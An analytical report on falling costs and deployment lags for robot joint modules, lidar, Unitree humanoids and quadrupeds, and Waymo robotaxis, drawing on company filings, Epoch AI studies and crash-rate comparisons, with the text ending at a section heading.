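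These parts account for much of the cost of a humanoid, a robot with roughly human form. Hesai, a lidar maker that now also makes joint modules, says the modules usually account for more than 50% of a humanoid's material cost, but it has an interest in a large estimate because it is trying to sell them. The consulting firm Bain & Company estimates that planetary roller screws and six-axis force sensors alone make up about 40% of production costs (reported in Qian, 2025, *Humanoid Robots' Production Costs to Drop 70% Over Next Decade, Report Says*). The two shares overlap, so they cannot be added.

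By comparison, lidar adds little to the cost of a humanoid. Bain estimates that a humanoid's parts and materials cost $40,000 to $50,000. One lidar at Hesai's average price would be about 0.4% of that, so even a free one would not noticeably change when the robot becomes cheaper than a worker.

### What joints cost

Public data on actuator prices are scarce. Hesai first recorded revenue from joint modules in the second quarter of 2026, when it shipped about 11,900 of them. Its non-lidar revenue that quarter implies an average price of at most about 3,780 yuan ($560) per module. In the third quarter, it shipped 23,405 modules, and its non-lidar product revenue was 3,330 yuan ($500) per module. That revenue includes sales of a new 3D camera, so the joints brought in less.

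The price fall of roughly 10% or more in one quarter is not a reliable trend. Hesai first made modules for robot hands and then added larger ones for the rest of the body, so the product changed between the two quarters. The robot maker Sharpa is the largest buyer of the modules. The price also may not cover the full cost, since the division that sells the joints and the camera lost 83 million yuan in the third quarter on revenue of 91 million.

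Hesai (2026) also claims that its modules produce about three times as much torque for their weight or volume as those of leading rivals, which it does not name, in a package 37% smaller. If that is true, the price for a given amount of torque may be falling faster than the price per module. Independent tests would have to confirm the claim before it could count as evidence.

Industrial robot arms provide a longer but indirect record of joint prices. An arm is mostly motors, reducers, encoders and the metal between them, so joint prices could hardly have fallen much faster over decades than arm prices, which fell 5% a year (11% when adjusted for quality).

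Bain forecasts a faster decline, with the price of roller screws and six-axis force sensors falling by 70–80% as more companies make them. Bain gives no separate end date for this fall, but its forecast for the whole robot runs to 2035. Spread over ten years, a 70–80% fall is 11–15% a year. Bain also expects mass production to bring down the cost of both parts within three to five years. If the entire fall came within five years, it would be 21–28% a year. Both rates are well below the 50% annual decline for Hesai's lidars.

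At a learning rate of 20%, a fall of 70–80% requires 5.4 to 7.2 doublings, so cumulative output would have to grow to roughly 40 to 150 times its current level. That is plausible for parts designed for humanoids, because few companies have made them in large numbers. Hesai expects to ship at least 100,000 joint modules in 2027, compared with 35,295 up to September 2026. If it also makes 10,000 a month for the rest of 2026, its cumulative output will more than quadruple by the end of 2027, and its costs would fall by almost 40% at a 20% learning rate. Ordinary motors, bearings and gears will probably become cheaper more slowly, because other industries have already made them in very large numbers.

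Bain forecasts that the production cost of the whole robot will fall by 60–70%, which would take more than cheaper screws and sensors. Even if the parts that make up 40% of the cost become 80% cheaper, the total falls by only 32%. The cost of the rest of the robot would have to fall by roughly half or more. Bain compares humanoids with electric and hybrid cars, whose material costs fell by 50–60% over the past decade, but this analogy does not measure joint prices.

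### Lidar in ordinary cars

Carmakers adopted lidar quickly once it became affordable. Hesai began shipping its AT series for ordinary cars in volume in July 2022 and delivered about 62,000 by the end of that year. In 2025 it shipped 1.38 million lidars for driver assistance, 22 times as many. It had won orders from 40 car brands for more than 160 models, and some cars priced below 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) had lidar.

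Lidar was still rare in new cars worldwide in 2025. Hesai claims more than 40% of that year's market for long-range car lidars, which suggests that carmakers bought fewer than 3.5 million. Even at one per car, those would equip less than 4% of the roughly 90 million vehicles sold worldwide. The share was much higher in China, where local brands and joint ventures sold most of the cars with lidar.

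Most of these cars still need a driver. At Level 2 automation, the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. Level 2 cars typically have one forward-facing lidar for functions such as adaptive cruise control. At Level 3, the car drives itself under limited conditions, and the driver takes over when the car signals. Hesai says Level 3 cars typically have three to six lidars, and several Level 3 models for which it had orders were due to enter production only in 2026 and 2027.

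A lidar supplies measurements, but software still has to recognise a cyclist, predict where she will go and decide whether to brake, all reliably enough that nobody needs to supervise it. The date when a private car is fitted with lidar is therefore neither a capability date nor a deployment date for automated driving. Private car owners also usually have no driver's wage to save, so comparing the sensor's price with the cost of a driver does little to explain why they buy it.

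The price of lidar was probably not the main obstacle to robotaxis, since removing the driver saves a wage. Spread over five years, even a $75,000 sensor would have cost $15,000 a year, less than the pay of a full-time driver in the United States. The rest of the driverless car cost money too, but early developers bought these sensors long before they could remove the driver. Hesai's annual report describes robotaxi companies as less sensitive to cost than carmakers because they put performance and quality first. The collapse in lidar prices spread driver assistance to millions of private cars while robotaxi developers were still working on software that could drive without supervision.

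## Humanoid and four-legged robots

Humanoid robots became much cheaper before they could do much useful work. The average price of humanoids sold by the Chinese company Unitree fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to about $25,000 in 2025, according to Robotics and Automation News. That is 46% a year, close to the rate for lidar. But most buyers in those years wanted humanoids for research or publicity rather than to do a worker's job.

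### Why the average price fell

Unitree, which Wang Xingxing founded in Hangzhou in 2016, claims to have shipped more humanoids in 2025 than any other company. It had to publish its sales and costs to list its shares in Shanghai, and the table below uses figures from its draft prospectus of May 2026. The unit cost is the cost of sales divided by the number of robots sold.

| Robot | Year | Sold | Average price (yuan) | Unit cost (yuan) | Gross margin |
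|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 2023 | 5 | 593,400 | 73,200 | 88% |
| Humanoid | 2024 | 412 | 260,400 | 80,100 | 69% |
| Humanoid | 2025 | 5,215 | 166,400 | 61,300 | 63% |
| Four-legged | 2023 | 3,121 | 38,300 | 21,500 | 44% |
| Four-legged | 2024 | 7,136 | 32,300 | 15,600 | 52% |
| Four-legged | 2025 | 23,037 | 30,300 | 13,100 | 57% |

The 2023 humanoid price is a poor baseline for measuring the price decline. Unitree sold only five humanoids that year, when few companies offered one, and says their price and margin are not comparable with those of later years. The average price fell by 36% between 2024 and 2025.

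Unitree's cumulative humanoid sales rose from 417 to 5,632 during 2025, or about 3.8 doublings. This gives a learning rate of 11%, meaning that prices fell 11% with each doubling. Starting from the five robots sold in 2023 gives 12%. Both figures are about a third of the rate for lidar and the long-run rate for robot arms. Humanoid prices fell quickly because cumulative sales grew more than 13-fold in a year, even though each doubling lowered prices relatively little.

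Even the 11% learning rate overstates how much cheaper the robots became to make, because it is calculated from prices. In 2025 the average price fell by 94,000 yuan, but the unit cost fell by only 18,800 yuan. The other four fifths of the price decline reduced Unitree's gross profit per robot. The learning rate calculated from costs is about 7%.

These rates depend on what counts as experience. Unitree's humanoids share some parts with its four-legged robots, which it had already sold for years. If we count both kinds from 2023 onwards, cumulative sales grew less than fourfold in 2025, and the learning rate rises to 21% for prices and 13% for costs. Including the robots Unitree sold before 2023 would raise both rates further.

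A shift to smaller robots explains another part of the decline. Unitree's first humanoid, the H1, is roughly the size of an adult. The medium-sized G1 followed in May 2024 and soon became the company's main humanoid. If the H1 had stayed at its 2023 average price of 593,400 yuan and the G1 at 85,000 yuan, the starting price of its basic version, a drop in the H1's share of sales from 34% in 2024 to 16% in 2025 would have been enough to produce the entire fall in the average price between those years.

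Unitree cut prices in 2025 to defend its market share against new competitors, so the shift cannot explain the whole price decline. But the price of the same model must have fallen by less than 36% that year, and its learning rate must have been below 11%.

The cheapest humanoids have become even cheaper. Unitree's R1 Air, which went on sale in 2025, starts at 29,900 yuan ($4,300), while comparable foreign robots cost between $30,000 and more than $130,000, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*. Unlike fixed-capability prices for language models, these comparisons don't hold ability constant.

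### Four-legged robots

Between 2023 and 2025, the unit cost of Unitree's four-legged robots fell by 22% a year and their average price by 11% a year, so the margin grew. Unitree attributes the savings to better production methods and larger purchases of parts. The learning rate for costs was at least 13%, and probably higher, since that calculation leaves out robots sold before 2023. As with humanoids, the mix of models changed.

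*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that Chinese makers have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics on quadruped prices by more than 90%. Entry-level models now cost about $1,600, but a cheap consumer robot is not equivalent to an industrial one, and the average quadruped from the Chinese maker Unitree sold for nearly three times that price. The 90% figure is a gap between manufacturers, not a yearly rate of decline.

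Quadrupeds are already used commercially for inspection, security and surveillance. Much of this work is walking somewhere and recording what is there, which doesn't require hands. Denain and Rivière therefore consider the growth of quadruped production a more reliable trend than the growth of humanoid production. They put Unitree's share of the world quadruped market at about 40%. *Unitree Going Public*, from the newsletter chinatechbite, gives roughly 70%. That looks too high, because the 26,032 quadrupeds Unitree built in 2025 were about a third of estimated world output.

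### Who buys humanoids

Unitree lists research, software development, education, performances and customer service as the main uses of its humanoids. It says in its prospectus that most humanoids on the market are still in application testing and that none has reached large-scale commercial use in everyday settings.

Unitree's customer list fits that description. Its largest customer in 2025 spent 52.9 million yuan on products of all kinds, enough to buy about 320 humanoids at the average price. The five largest customers accounted for only 12% of revenue. An order from one factory for thousands of humanoids would have shown up in these figures.

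Publicity drove some of the demand. In January 2025, sixteen H1 robots danced on the Spring Festival gala, a television show widely watched in China. Unitree's sales within China grew 5.5-fold that year, and the company partly credits the performance. It also spent 61 million yuan on advertising and promotion that year, nearly three times what it spent on its project to build a general-purpose AI model for robots.

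Demand of this kind can fade. Unitree's revenue grew by 333% in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it was only 69% higher than a year earlier, and profit was 53% lower, according to Yicai's *Chinese Robot Makers Soar as Unitree Closes In on USD619 Million IPO* (2026). Unitree expected growth of 36–45% for the first half of 2026 and warns that falling demand for rented robots could start a price war among manufacturers. Prices might then keep falling even if the robots became no more useful.

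Investors are betting that the robots will improve. Institutions bid for more than 2,700 times the shares initially offered to them in Unitree's IPO, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Unitree plans to spend 48% of the money it raises on AI models for its robots.

### How fast production could grow

Denain and Rivière ask how quickly manufacturers could respond if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They begin with current output.

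| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output, 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | About 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |

If these trends continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière give little weight to that figure. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and today's buyers are not typical of those who would want a robot for work.

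They use wars to study the effect of a sudden surge in demand. The table shows the factor by which yearly output grew before and after each shock, and the ratio of the two factors.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
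| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0× | 4.65× | 4.65 |
| Small video-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière put the ratio at 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases, which exclude rubber and drones. A shock of that size would cut the doubling time to 5–8 months for quadrupeds and 10–16 months for the more mature types, though the lower ratio gives closer to 20 months for arms because their output now grows so slowly. They also consider a shock at the end of 2027, when humanoid output might be 200,000 a year. Three years of accelerated growth would raise it to 10–30 million a year.

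Six wartime cases are weak evidence, and they could mislead in either direction. Governments at war can order car factories to build tanks, and robot makers have no such power. But a machine that could replace most manual workers might attract far more money than any product in the table.

Denain and Rivière therefore also look at what manufacturers would need. Building a new factory takes 6 to 9 months in China if cost is not a constraint, and more than two years in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant in the United States takes 6 to 10 months. To build 10 million humanoids a year, the industry would need about 110 million square feet of factory space, equal to roughly 20 of Tesla's Texas plants, and between 40,000 and 120,000 workers to run it.

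The estimate of the factory space needed to make 10 million robots depends heavily on one company's plans. Agility Robotics has a 70,000-square-foot plant that makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year, with a target of 10,000. Denain and Rivière assume the plant will reach 60% of that target. At the plant's present output per square foot, making the 10 million robots would take 12 to 40 times as much space as they estimate.

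Parts set a tighter limit. Cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings are plentiful, but the precision reducers in robot joints are not. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, and a fairly simple humanoid needs six. It also needs four of another type, of which the world makes about two million a year. Together, these supplies would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times current output, if no other industry bought any.

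Robots with nimble hands could need at least three times as many reducers, though many warehouse and light factory jobs don't require such hands. Denain and Rivière also expect reducer supply to grow at least fourfold by 2030 on current plans, and think growth of 10 to 30 times is plausible after a demand shock.

They combine these limits into ranges for yearly output at the end of 2030, three years after the imagined shock:

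| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Would need unusual luck or very fast expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

These assume that robots first become useful enough to cause the shock, so they are not forecasts of what will happen by 2030. They also assume that humans do the engineering and other work, so they leave out robots that help build more robots.

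The lower range for humanoids, combined with learning rates, gives a rough idea of future costs. If output has doubled every six months, manufacturers had built about 21,000 humanoids by the end of 2025. Reaching 1.5 to 3 million a year would multiply that total roughly a hundredfold, or by six to seven doublings. Costs would fall by nearly 40% at Unitree's 7% learning rate and by more than 75% at a rate of 20%. Over five years, that is between 9% and 25% a year, so even a boom in production would be unlikely to sustain a decline of 46% a year.

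### What robots can do unaided

Humanoid robots are already athletic. Unitree's H1 performed the first backflip by an electric humanoid in early 2024 and ran at more than 5 metres per second in 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. Handling unfamiliar objects is much harder because it requires more precision. An error of 10 centimetres rarely matters when a robot crosses a room, but it makes the robot miss a glass it is reaching for.

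Epoch AI's 2026 review of robot autonomy considers the best robot for each of 14 tasks, whatever its shape. It excludes robots that follow a fixed script or have a human operator, which rules out most industrial arms. Eleven of the tasks involve handling objects. Epoch AI found robots in regular commercial use for only one of those 11, picking and moving varied goods in warehouses. The table gives the evidence for some of these tasks.

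| Task | Success rate | Speed compared with a person | Transfer to new objects or places | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied warehouse goods | Over 99%, from interviews with roboticists | Close to human | Many kinds of object, in a space designed for the robot | Commercial use |
| Sorting packages | 95%, claimed by the robot maker Figure | About 4 times slower | None shown | Works in the laboratory |
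| Folding laundry | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans | 5 to 10 times slower or more | 50 new items in a new home | Works in the laboratory |
| Tidying a bedroom | No rate given; often fails at first try | Slow | New homes and objects, according to the developer | Works in the laboratory |
| Threading shoelaces | 83% | About 5 times slower | None shown | Severe limits |
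| Cleaning a whole kitchen | No robot has done all of it | 40% to 4 times slower on parts of it | Some new homes, for parts of the task | Severe limits |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Only fragments shown | Not known | None shown | Early research |

Speed matters less than it appears to, because robots can work long hours. A robot that is four times slower than a person but runs for 20 hours a day does five hours' worth of human work. The main bottleneck, according to Epoch AI, is transfer, or applying a skill learned in one setting to another. Developers usually train a robot for a particular task in a particular place, and success there is weak evidence that it could cope with a different lock, kitchen or parcel. This is less of a problem in a warehouse, where the owner can keep the surroundings constant, than in a household or on a building site, where they keep changing.

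Developers have made some progress on transfer between tasks. Most leading developers now train a large model on broad data and then adapt it to each task. The Toyota Research Institute compared such a model with single-task models in 1,800 trials with real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The general model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly all tasks. For harder tasks, though, developers still have to adapt the model with data from the task itself.

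### Reliability at work

A success rate that looks high in a demonstration can be too low for a job. If a robot handles 500 packages an hour with a 95% success rate, it fails 25 times an hour. At 99% it fails five times an hour, and at 99.9% it fails once every two hours. Errors also accumulate across steps, so a robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes ten steps in a row only 60% of the time.

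Robots in commercial warehouses exceed 99% reliability and possibly reach 99.9%, according to roboticists Epoch AI interviewed. That range is a reasonable guide to what employers require for simple handling, but not a universal standard. Dropping a parcel does little harm if the robot can pick it up again, whereas seating a connector badly could ruin an expensive product. In Figure's one-hour demonstration of package sorting, the robot sometimes struggled but recovered without a long stoppage.

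The Chinese battery maker CATL makes the strongest claim for a humanoid in a factory. It says humanoids plug connectors into its battery packs with 99% reliability and at human speed. This would be a notable achievement, because the connectors sit on flexible cables, which are very hard for robots to handle. But the 99% is CATL's own number and covers one operation. The 95% for Figure's robot is also a company claim, but outsiders can check it because Figure released the hour of video uncut.

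Company reports of sustained work are more convincing evidence than demonstrations. DYNA Robotics reports that its robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99% passed inspection. In a separate 24-hour run, one robot folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. Towels and napkins are uniform, so they are much easier to fold than a basket of mixed clothes. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for six months, but people had to take over by remote control in many unusual situations.

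None of the best-established handling robots is a humanoid. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks and stows goods. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes from containers and costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, at least 20 times the starting price of Unitree's G1 humanoid. Companies buy Stretch because it can do the unloading. In a demonstration, a G1 watered plants but spilled water on the floor and poured some directly onto the leaves.

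Shipment figures are more reliable than performance claims, but they measure sales rather than useful work. UBTech, another Chinese manufacturer, reported sales of 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, and Leju sold 910 humanoids of all sizes between 2023 and 2025. chinatechbite reports that Unitree has now built more than 10,000 G1s. This is plausible, since Unitree had made 6,270 humanoids of all models by the end of 2025, but it would have had to build at least 3,700 more in 2026. Tesla has announced small-batch trial production of its third-generation Optimus humanoid, according to Unitree's prospectus. Robotics and Automation News still describes industry demand as largely confined to pilot projects.

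### Whether humanoids have a capability date

Humanoids don't yet have a capability date as general manual workers, because no robot of any shape is as reliable as a competent person outside the laboratory at most of the handling tasks that Epoch AI reviewed. Without that date, their deployment lag can't be measured. Thousands of humanoids have already been sold, but these sales don't count as deployment in the sense used for other cases.

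However, if CATL's figure is right, plugging in battery connectors may be the first single factory task for which a humanoid has a capability date. Confirming this would require comparing the robots with CATL's workers under the same conditions. Purpose-built machines have probably already reached their capability date for picking varied goods and unloading boxes.

Because the price fell first, a humanoid might already be cheaper than a worker by the time it is reliable enough for a job. Low prices may also help robots become capable sooner. Universities and software developers are among Unitree's main customers, and lower prices let more of them work on what the robots still can't do.

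## Robotaxis

A robotaxi carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs the largest such service in the United States. It publishes the distance its cars cover without a driver, and outside researchers have compared its crashes with those of human drivers, so the evidence on capability is much better than for humanoids. Yet eleven years after the first passenger rode alone in a driverless car, such cars provide only about 1% of American ride-hailing trips.

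### From one passenger to half a million rides a week

On 20 October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through residential streets in Austin, Texas. Waymo (2023) calls him the first person to ride in a fully autonomous vehicle. Mahan had ridden in Google's cars before, with a test driver and a police escort in 2012 and in a closed parking lot in 2014, according to Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016). The 2015 car was a small prototype with a top speed of 25 miles an hour.

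Two years later Waymo began running minivans in Arizona with nobody behind the wheel. Korosec (2017), in *Google’s Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service*, put their number at about 100. According to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020), a few hundred selected customers could ride in them from the summer of 2019 but had to agree not to discuss the experience. On 8 October 2020 Waymo opened the service to everyone in part of the Phoenix area. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024.

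Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling every five months, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. eWeek expected a million a week by early 2026 if that pace continued. But growth slowed, and in September 2026 Waymo was completing just over half a million paid rides a week in 15 cities, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*.

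Waymo does not disclose its fleet by city. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix at the start of September 2026. Some of the newest cities had a few dozen each. The whole fleet was about 4,000 in October, and Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later.

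### Crashes compared with human drivers

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. Its figures work out to about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 for human drivers, and three serious ones, compared with 58. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 79–85% for the first reduction and 85–99% for the second, allowing only for chance variation in Waymo's own counts.

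Waymo builds the human benchmark from police reports and traffic counts for the same counties, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. The company has an interest in the result, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require and publishes the data for others to check.

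Peer-reviewed versions of the analysis have similar results. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did (confidence interval 87–99%). None of the eleven crash types examined was significantly more common for Waymo.

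The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% below the human rate. Allowing for chance variation in the 64 crashes gives an interval of roughly 60–76% for the reduction.

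| City | Driverless miles to June 2026 | Injury crashes against human drivers (Waymo) | Police-reportable crashes against human drivers, 2021–2024 (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 84% fewer | 4% more |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 87% fewer | Not studied |

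The IIHS figure for Austin is weak evidence because it is based on only 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers would have had two or three such crashes over that distance. The gap in San Francisco may arise because IIHS counted minor collisions as well as injuries and its data end in 2024. Waymo's weighting also probably raises the human benchmark there, since dense neighbourhoods have more crashes. By the independent IIHS figures alone, Waymo was moderately safer than human drivers in San Francisco and much safer in Phoenix and Los Angeles.

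The IIHS paper *Rise of the machines* found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human drivers. This is evidence against the common worry that driverless cars brake unexpectedly and leave other drivers to run into them. The reduction was larger, at 91%, for crashes in which Waymo's cars rear-ended others. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance liability claims that also found substantial reductions compared with human drivers in the same postal areas.

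None of these comparisons covers freeways, and the cities in Waymo's data get little or no snow. The comparisons therefore support claims only about ordinary streets in mild climates, where most of the rides have taken place.

### Choosing the capability date

Mahan's 2015 ride is too early to serve as the capability date. It showed that the car could complete a trip, but a single trip is almost no evidence of reliability. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 800,000 miles without one before the chance of doing so at the human rate fell below 5%. For serious injuries, at 0.21 per million miles, it would need about 14 million miles.

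*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a conversation between the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars. Lee says that ten years earlier, Waymo's software already handled 99% of cases correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

Good evidence of reliability arrived in December 2023, when Waymo (2023) published a comparison based on just over 7 million driverless miles. It reported 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which the peer-reviewed version lowered to 80%. However, a system can be reliable before anyone can prove it. The most reasonable capability date is October 2020, when Waymo began offering driverless rides to the general public and kept doing so. That date is not certain, because most of the 7 million miles probably date from 2023 and so include little of the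 early service in suburban Phoenix.

The deployment date for robotaxis is when they provide 10% of American ride-hailing trips, the same share of work used for robot arms. Robotaxis have not reached that share, so each lag below is still growing.

| Possible capability date | Event | Lag to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | First passenger alone on public roads | Over 11 years |
| October 2017 | Minivans in Arizona with nobody at the wheel | Over 9 years |
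| October 2020 | Service open to the public in Phoenix | Over 6 years |
| December 2023 | Crash comparison over 7 million miles | About 3 years |

Robotaxis seem to spread very slowly if a forecaster measures the lag from the first impressive demonstration. Measuring from statistical proof instead cuts the lag to a little over a quarter of that, which is not much longer than the time it takes to design a new car.

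### What a driverless ride costs

Waymo has not published a cost per mile, so the break-even date is uncertain, but its ride and fleet figures allow a rough estimate of the car's cost per ride. Half a million rides a week from 4,000 cars is about 125 per car, or 6,500 a year. If an equipped car costs $150,000 and lasts five years, it costs $30,000 a year, or about $4.60 a ride, ignoring interest. A human driver who earns $20 an hour and completes two rides an hour costs $10 a ride, not counting the car.

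The average ride in California was 4.25 miles in the third quarter of 2026, so the robotaxi costs about $1.09 per passenger mile and the driver about $2.35. On these assumptions, the robotaxi already costs less than the driver, as long as it gives at least about eight rides a day.

Hardware costs are falling. Waymo's sixth-generation equipment has 13 cameras and four lidars, down from 29 and five in the fifth, and the company is adding vehicles from Zeekr and Hyundai. The Chinese operator Baidu put the cost of its 2021 robotaxi at 480,000 yuan and the price of its 2024 model at 204,600 yuan (about $28,000), a fall of 25% a year. These are announced prices for two different cars, so they are weaker evidence than a manufacturer's accounts. At Waymo's level of use, a $28,000 car would cost 86 cents a ride, saving less than $4 a ride compared with the $150,000 car.

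A robotaxi service also needs people, including remote workers who help cars that get stuck. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 such stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, about four per 100 rides. If each took five minutes of a worker's time at $30 an hour, the cost would be 10 cents a ride. Paying staff while they wait for calls would raise it, though probably not enough to matter. Cleaning, charging and repairing the cars at depots is likely to cost more. One depot worker on $50,000 a year for every ten cars would add 77 cents a ride.

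Empty driving adds to all the costs that rise with distance. Waymo's cars in California had no passenger for 47.9% of their miles in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. They drove about 8.2 miles for every 4.25-mile ride. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, that cars were preparing new areas, or that a pause in freeway driving had left them poorly distributed. Remote help per mile stayed the same, so empty cars also needed remote workers.

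These sums suggest that a busy robotaxi may already be cheaper to run than a car with a driver, but they cannot establish it because they leave out insurance, buildings and the years of development spending that Waymo has yet to recover. Waymo's ridership was already growing quickly when its rides cost more than Uber's. In spring 2025, the price-comparison app Obi found that the average ride in San Francisco cost about $20 with Waymo and less than $16 with Uber.

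### Whether cheaper cars shortened the wait

Three companies tried to run robotaxis with cheaper vehicles than Waymo's, and their experience is a rough test of how much the hardware price mattered.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, fitted its sensors to the Chevrolet Bolt, a small, inexpensive electric car. Cruise carried passengers without a driver in San Francisco in the same years as Waymo. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise had a higher crash rate than Waymo, based on about 750,000 driverless miles for Cruise and one million for Waymo. Many of the crashes were minor, and the totals are small.

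In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just knocked down, then dragged her along the road. California suspended the company's permits that month, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable Cruise crashes between 2021 and 2024 but had no mileage data to calculate a rate. Cruise failed because it lost the trust of regulators and later of General Motors, and a cheaper base car did not help with that.

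Tesla is a stronger test because it relies on cameras and leaves out lidar. In October 2016 it announced that every car it made had the hardware for full self-driving. Its robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. Tesla thus had cheap hardware almost nine years before it could offer even a supervised taxi ride, and it soon had that hardware in hundreds of thousands of cars. Cotra thinks software was the main bottleneck for self-driving cars, and Tesla's record fits that view. Leaving out lidar may even have lengthened the delay by making the software harder to develop.

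It is also impossible to say whether Tesla's cars are yet as reliable as human drivers, because only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to IIHS. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types for every company that files reports, but that mix does not show how often each company's cars crash.

It is unclear how much cheap cars have helped Baidu. The company reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, six months after Waymo had reported the same number with much more expensive cars. But taxi fares in China are far lower than in the United States, so Baidu's service might not have been affordable there with cars like Waymo's.

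Cheap hardware does little for a company whose software is not ready. It could matter more now that operators with working software need tens of thousands of cars and have to raise the money for them.

### What filled the eleven years

Technical reliability accounts for the five years from Mahan's ride to the public service in Phoenix. Waymo had the cars and the money but was not yet willing to let strangers ride without a driver. Reliability also held it back later. Waymo stopped driving on freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. The pause coincided with a dip in its Californian ridership.

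From 2020 to 2024 Waymo expanded one city at a time. It took about two years to go from Phoenix to San Francisco and another to reach Los Angeles. This stage has since become much shorter. On 1 September 2026 Waymo opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver, and in late October it added nearly 250 square miles across five existing markets within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Validation therefore explains perhaps three or four years of the wait, and would take less time for another company starting today with equally good software.

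The effect of regulation is harder to isolate, because Waymo can test in a city while it waits for permission. In San Diego, a rare case where the effect is visible, California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion in mid-August 2026 and the service opened about two weeks later, so the permit was probably the last obstacle. But California also has well over half of Waymo's estimated fleet, even though it demands more of operators than most states. Strict rules may have delayed Waymo by months in particular cities, but they are unlikely to have delayed it by years nationally.

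Since about 2024, the main constraint has been building and operating a larger fleet. Lee expects this to take years, even though Waymo's technology works, because factories and regulatory approval are slow. Waymo raised $5 billion in debt in September 2026 to speed up its expansion. Reaching 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 would mean doubling the fleet every six months, and each new car needs a charger and someone to maintain it.

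Vehicle cost was not the main constraint in any period of this history. It must have influenced how many cars Waymo bought, but the company never had proven software and a clear plan to expand and then waited for cheaper cars. Falling prices did help to widen the adoption of robot arms.

### The share of trips without a driver

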